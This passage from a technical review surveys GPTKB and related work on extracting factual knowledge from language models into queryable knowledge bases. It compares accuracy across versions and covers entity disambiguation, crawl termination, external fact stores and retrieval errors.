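Two later versions used stronger models. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, took the facts from GPT-5.1 and changed how the software tells entities apart. For each version, the researchers had a language model compare 1,000 triples with the results of a web search:

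| Version | Source of the facts | Triples | Entities | Cost | True | False | Entities also in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 31% | 7% | 37% |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 75.5% | 19.5% | 43% |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 92.8% | 0.5% | 63% |

Most of the remaining triples were "plausible", meaning that the web pages neither confirmed nor contradicted them. This category fell from 61% of triples in the first version to 5% in version 1.5, so the shares of true and false triples could both rise. The researchers also changed the categories between versions. Test crawls of about 20,000 entities each give a better comparison of models. In these crawls, web pages confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o mini and 78% of those from the larger GPT-4o.

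Human checkers judged 75% of 100 triples from version 1.5 to be true, and 94.5% of 200 triples from version 2.0. Some of that improvement may come from the short description that version 2.0 gives every entity, which helps a checker work out what a triple is about. When the automatic judge wasn't given the subject's description, it rated only 80% of the triples as true (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026, *GPTKB 2.0*).

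The overlap with Wikidata is also approximate. In a separate sample of 2,000 subjects from the first version, it was about 30% instead of 37%. An entity missing from Wikidata may be real but obscure, or it may be invented, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI" in the first version. In version 2.0, web pages confirmed that 90.5% of the entities missing from Wikidata exist.

### Twenty-one countries or 365

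The first two versions mostly identified an entity by its name, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* counted as one entity, while "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" counted as two. Such errors can make a count badly wrong. The Eurozone has 21 members, but the GPT-5.1 crawl lists 365 when names are the identifiers. Version 2.0 lists 30, partly because some entries list a country and its government separately.

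Version 2.0 reduces these errors by checking each entity as the crawl finds it. The software retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar names, and a language model reads their descriptions along with the new triple. The model then picks a match or classifies the entity as new. A new entity gets its own identifier and a description based on the triple, so a *Munich* listed among an actor's notable works is described as a film. The software then compares the new entity with all others of exactly the same name, since the five most similar may not include the right one. The finished knowledge base has 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law". In samples of 100 merges of each kind, 98 were correct for entities with identical names and 91 for entities with different names.

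### Queries over the copy

Once the triples are in a store, SPARQL can count, filter and join them. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT gave a vague reply when asked how many individual people it knew. The same question, written as a query over version 1.5, returned 1,200,692.

They also grouped 2.7 million dates by year. The eighteenth century has two sharp peaks, in 1753 and 1758, when Carl Linnaeus published the books that the scientific names of plants and animals are based on. Most of the triples behind the peaks record when someone first described a species. An ordinary search of a triple store can find every entity connected with a given year, but this is very hard for a model that answers from its weights, because the search starts from the value.

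Some values must be converted before a range query can use them. Version 1.5 gives the height of Singapore's Merlion statue as the text "8.6 metres", so someone has to separate the number from the unit before a filter for statues taller than 5 metres can use it. Ghosh and colleagues had to convert their dates in a similar way before they could count them.

The website for version 2.0 includes a language-model agent, so users don't have to write SPARQL. The agent turns a question such as "What is Budapest known for?" into a query and displays the query with the answer. It first has to find the identifier for Budapest and a suitable relation, in this case `notableFor`.

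### What copying can't repair

Copying facts into a table doesn't correct the false ones. Ghosh and colleagues checked triples from GPTKB version 1.5 by hand until they had found 50 that they couldn't confirm. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one. For example, one triple assigned William McKinley to the wrong congressional district in Ohio. Another nine had an obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subject, and in the last nine the relation made little sense. None of GPTKB's triples comes with a source, so a user who doubts one has to check it elsewhere. A join will also carry a false triple into further answers.

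Omissions are harder to notice. Marriage is symmetric, but only 16% of the spouse triples in version 1.5 have a matching reverse triple. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing triples, it supplied nine, returned nothing for 13 and gave a wrong answer for the rest. A database can fill this gap with a rule that adds the reverse of every marriage, though the rule would also add the reverse of false ones. A similar rule can't restore a missing record of a chancellor, because nothing else in the store implies that he held the office.

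The names of relations make queries hard to write. Even after merging, version 2.0 has 207,633 of them, far more than a conventional knowledge base. One is `distanceToDresden`, which links Chemnitz to "75km". A query for the distance between two cities would miss this record unless the person writing it knew that the relation's name included Dresden. Merging more aggressively creates a different problem. In version 1.5, the software merged "founder" with "founder of", which run in opposite directions, so the records no longer reliably show who founded what.

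The format also can't store qualifiers. In the first version, Hu and colleagues used OpenAI's structured output partly to stop the model from adding them, and version 2.0 still stores plain triples. It could record that Merkel was chancellor and, separately, that something about her began in 2005, but it couldn't connect the date to the office. The query for the chancellor on 1 January 2010 therefore can't run, even if GPT-5.1 could have supplied every date. Updating the facts requires crawling a newer model or building a separate mechanism to find stale ones.

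### Crawls that end and crawls that don't

The researchers stopped the first two large crawls at a fixed depth, so it was unclear whether such a crawl would ever finish. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and Germany's DAX 40 share index. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs ended within a few hours, when the model stopped naming new entities. The Babylon runs found about 1,670 entities each.

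The crawl was less reliable in other settings. When the researchers ran the Babylon crawl once in each of ten languages, the Italian, German and French versions were still running after 96 hours. They kept producing slight variations on earlier names, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Of five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 finished. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples about Babylon, most of them apparently invented, when the researchers stopped it. Another model, Teuken, kept adding the same syllable to the end of a king's name, and each longer name counted as a new entity.

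Repeated runs produced knowledge bases of similar size but different contents. For each pair of runs, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entity names in both by the number in either. The average was 0.33 for Babylon and 0.51 for the share index. For two lists of equal length, 0.33 means half the names on each list also appear on the other. Counting near-identical names as matches raised the agreement to between 58% and 69%, so part of the difference is in wording. Well-known entities recurred much more often than obscure ones.

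A crawl that ends isn't necessarily complete, then. It has run out of new names to follow, but a second run would find others.

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) turns the method into a public tool. A user chooses a model, a topic and a starting entity, watches the crawl as it runs, and downloads the result as an SQL database. The largest run so far covered Germany, starting from Berlin, and extracted 223,237 triples in 6.3 days from Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. The same model produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco when prompted in Spanish and 51,200 in English, so any single crawl is best treated as a lower bound on what a model has stored.

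The smaller models that people are likely to use with the tool also make more mistakes when they merge entities. In a blind check of 61 merges, 78% were correct. A more cautious setting raised this to 87% in the crawl where the researchers tried it, but left 1,104 entities, compared with 662 under the standard setting. Endless crawls also remain a problem. The model gpt-oss-120b, which finished the Babylon crawl in about an hour in 2025, hit a six-hour limit in 2026.

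### Keeping facts outside from the start

Copying facts out of a model means that the model must first memorize them. There is a limit to how many it can hold. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can take at most $2^{bP}$ different forms. To store $N$ unrelated facts, each with $V$ possible objects, it needs a different form for each of the $V^N$ combinations, so

$$V^N \leq 2^{bP}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad N \leq \frac{bP}{\log_2 V}$$

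With a billion 16-bit parameters and 200 possible birth cities, $N$ can't exceed about 2.1 billion. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the limit is about 260 million.

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning* (2025), Sam Houliston and colleagues proved that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can recall from its weights, and that querying a database removes this limit. The model only has to learn to write the query and copy the result, and neither skill gets harder as the database grows. *T1* (2025) has a similar theorem about arithmetic. A model that checks sums without a tool has to memorize more as the table of sums grows, but it doesn't have to memorize anything if a tool checks them.

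These theorems concern how many facts a model can store in its weights. Storage capacity is rarely the main obstacle for large models and well-known facts, since they already store many facts that they fail to recall or combine. Tool use can also help with recalling and combining facts, but only if the model writes the right query.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (since retitled with "Limited Memory"), trained small models to look facts up from the start of pre-training. GPT-4o first marked the facts in 1,000 documents. The researchers used these to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples and a training text with a lookup before each fact. In "Merkel was born in Hamburg", for instance,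 a lookup for Merkel's birthplace and the value returned by the database would come before "Hamburg".

In training, the model predicts every token except the returned values. If $R$ is the set of positions that hold those values, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin R} \log p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \ldots, w_1)$$

Training therefore rewards the model for writing the right lookup and for using the value it returns, but not for guessing "Hamburg" before the database supplies it. When the trained model writes a lookup, software finds the stored entry closest to it in meaning and inserts that entry's value into the text.

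Zhao and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size, trained on the same text. In biographies written by the 382-million-parameter models, a reference source supported 31.9% of claims with lookups and 14.0% without. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters and no lookups, scored 34.0%. The comparison with Llama 2 favours the small model, because its database came from Wikipedia, which is also the usual reference for this test. On LAMA, a sentence-completion test, the gain from lookups was smaller, from 52.0% to 58.1%. A slightly smaller model scored 75.8% on LAMA with whole Wikipedia articles in its prompt and 58.7% with lookups.

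The clearest advantage is easier maintenance. Deleting a record makes the model forget a fact, and in a standard test of forgetting, this left its other abilities intact. But each lookup takes one entity and one relation and returns one value, so a lookup can't list every city in a country or find those above a certain size. Zhao and colleagues place multi-hop questions outside the scope of their work.

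### Nineteen two-hop questions

An existing model can also use an external store without new training. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) store each fact as a "Knowledge Object", a triple with a note of its origin. The software computes a key from the subject and the relation. A small language model identifies a question's subject and relation, the software fetches the record with the matching key, and a larger model writes the answer.

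They compared this with putting all the facts into the prompt, using invented data about drugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly every question about single facts correctly with up to 7,000 facts in the prompt, but 8,000 did not fit. At 7,000 facts, each question cost $0.57 with the full prompt and $0.002 with the store. Summarizing the facts saved space, but a short summary of 2,000 facts lost 60% of them.

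On two-hop questions, the store did better even with only 500 facts. The model answered 15 of 19 questions correctly (78.9%) with the store, compared with 6 of 19 (31.6%) when the prompt contained all 500 facts. With so few questions, a single answer changes either score by more than 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are about 57% to 91% for the store and 15% to 54% for the prompt. The store was probably better on questions like these, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to rely on.

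The low score for the prompt is also surprising, because the large open models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt stated the facts. The drug questions may have been harder. One example required finding the drug that inhibits two given proteins and then a measurement for that drug. The first step works back from two objects to a subject that matches both. A key made from a subject and a relation doesn't support that kind of search by itself, but a SPARQL query can do it by making the subject a variable.

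### Sets as regions

A store can also be something that software learns, and still have set operations. In 2020, Hongyu Ren, Weihua Hu and Jure Leskovec introduced Query2Box, a neural network trained on the triples of a knowledge base. It represents each entity as a point and each set of answers as a box, with a centre $c$ and a half-width $o$ in every dimension. An entity $v$ belongs to the set if it lies inside the box:

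$$c - o \leq v \leq c + o$$

Following a relation moves the box and enlarges it, so $(c, o)$ becomes $(c + c_r,\; o + o_r)$, where $c_r$ and $o_r$ are learned for that relation. Starting from the office of chancellor, one step should give a box that contains all its holders, and a second step should give a box that contains all their birthplaces. When two conditions must both hold, the method finds a smaller box where the two sets overlap. For "either ... or", it keeps separate boxes until the end. It can't handle "not", because the region outside a box isn't a box. A successor called BetaE uses probability distributions instead of boxes and can handle "not".

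A neural network can carry a whole set of entities through a chain, which language models do badly unless they write out the steps. It can also find an answer when a link is missing from the knowledge base, where a join would return nothing. But its answers are inexact, because it ranks entities by their distance from the box that represents the query, and someone has to choose a cut-off. The query also has to be in formal terms already.

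### From a question to the right record

Turning an ordinary question into such terms remains a source of error for every store in this section. Zahn and Chana's system missed four two-hop questions, each time because it didn't split the question into the right two lookups. It also failed on 20% of questions with unusual wording. For example, a user might ask for the "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" when the store lists the relation as "Ki for EGFR inhibition". GPTKB makes this step harder, because the same kind of fact may be under `notableFor`, `knownFor` or `notableWork`. A query that uses only one of these is valid and returns real rows, so the user gets no warning that others are missing.

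A missing record can have different effects depending on how the software searches the store. A search by exact key returns an empty result. A search by similarity may return the nearest record instead, so a query for a missing birthplace could return another person's. Zhao and colleagues' software rejects matches below a minimum similarity to reduce this risk, but any such limit will also reject some correct matches.

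Similarity search works especially poorly when many records are nearly alike. Zahn and Chana wrote groups of statements that differed only in details such as the year of a trial and the measured value. A standard similarity search ranked the right statement first only 20% of the time, and adding a comparison of exact keys raised this rate to 100%. The similarity search made no errors on their ordinary drug data, so the problem depends on what the store contains.

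Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, found a similar problem when they stored facts about 150 films in small sets of extra weights, one set per film. In a test with 30 films, adding a film's own weights to a language model raised its score on new questions about that film from 1.7% to 30%. They then withheld those weights and had software choose the most similar film's weights instead. The choices were sensible, often another film by the same director, but the score stayed at 1.7% because weights trained on one film don't contain the facts about another. Since the questions usually name the film, matching the title would have found the right weights.
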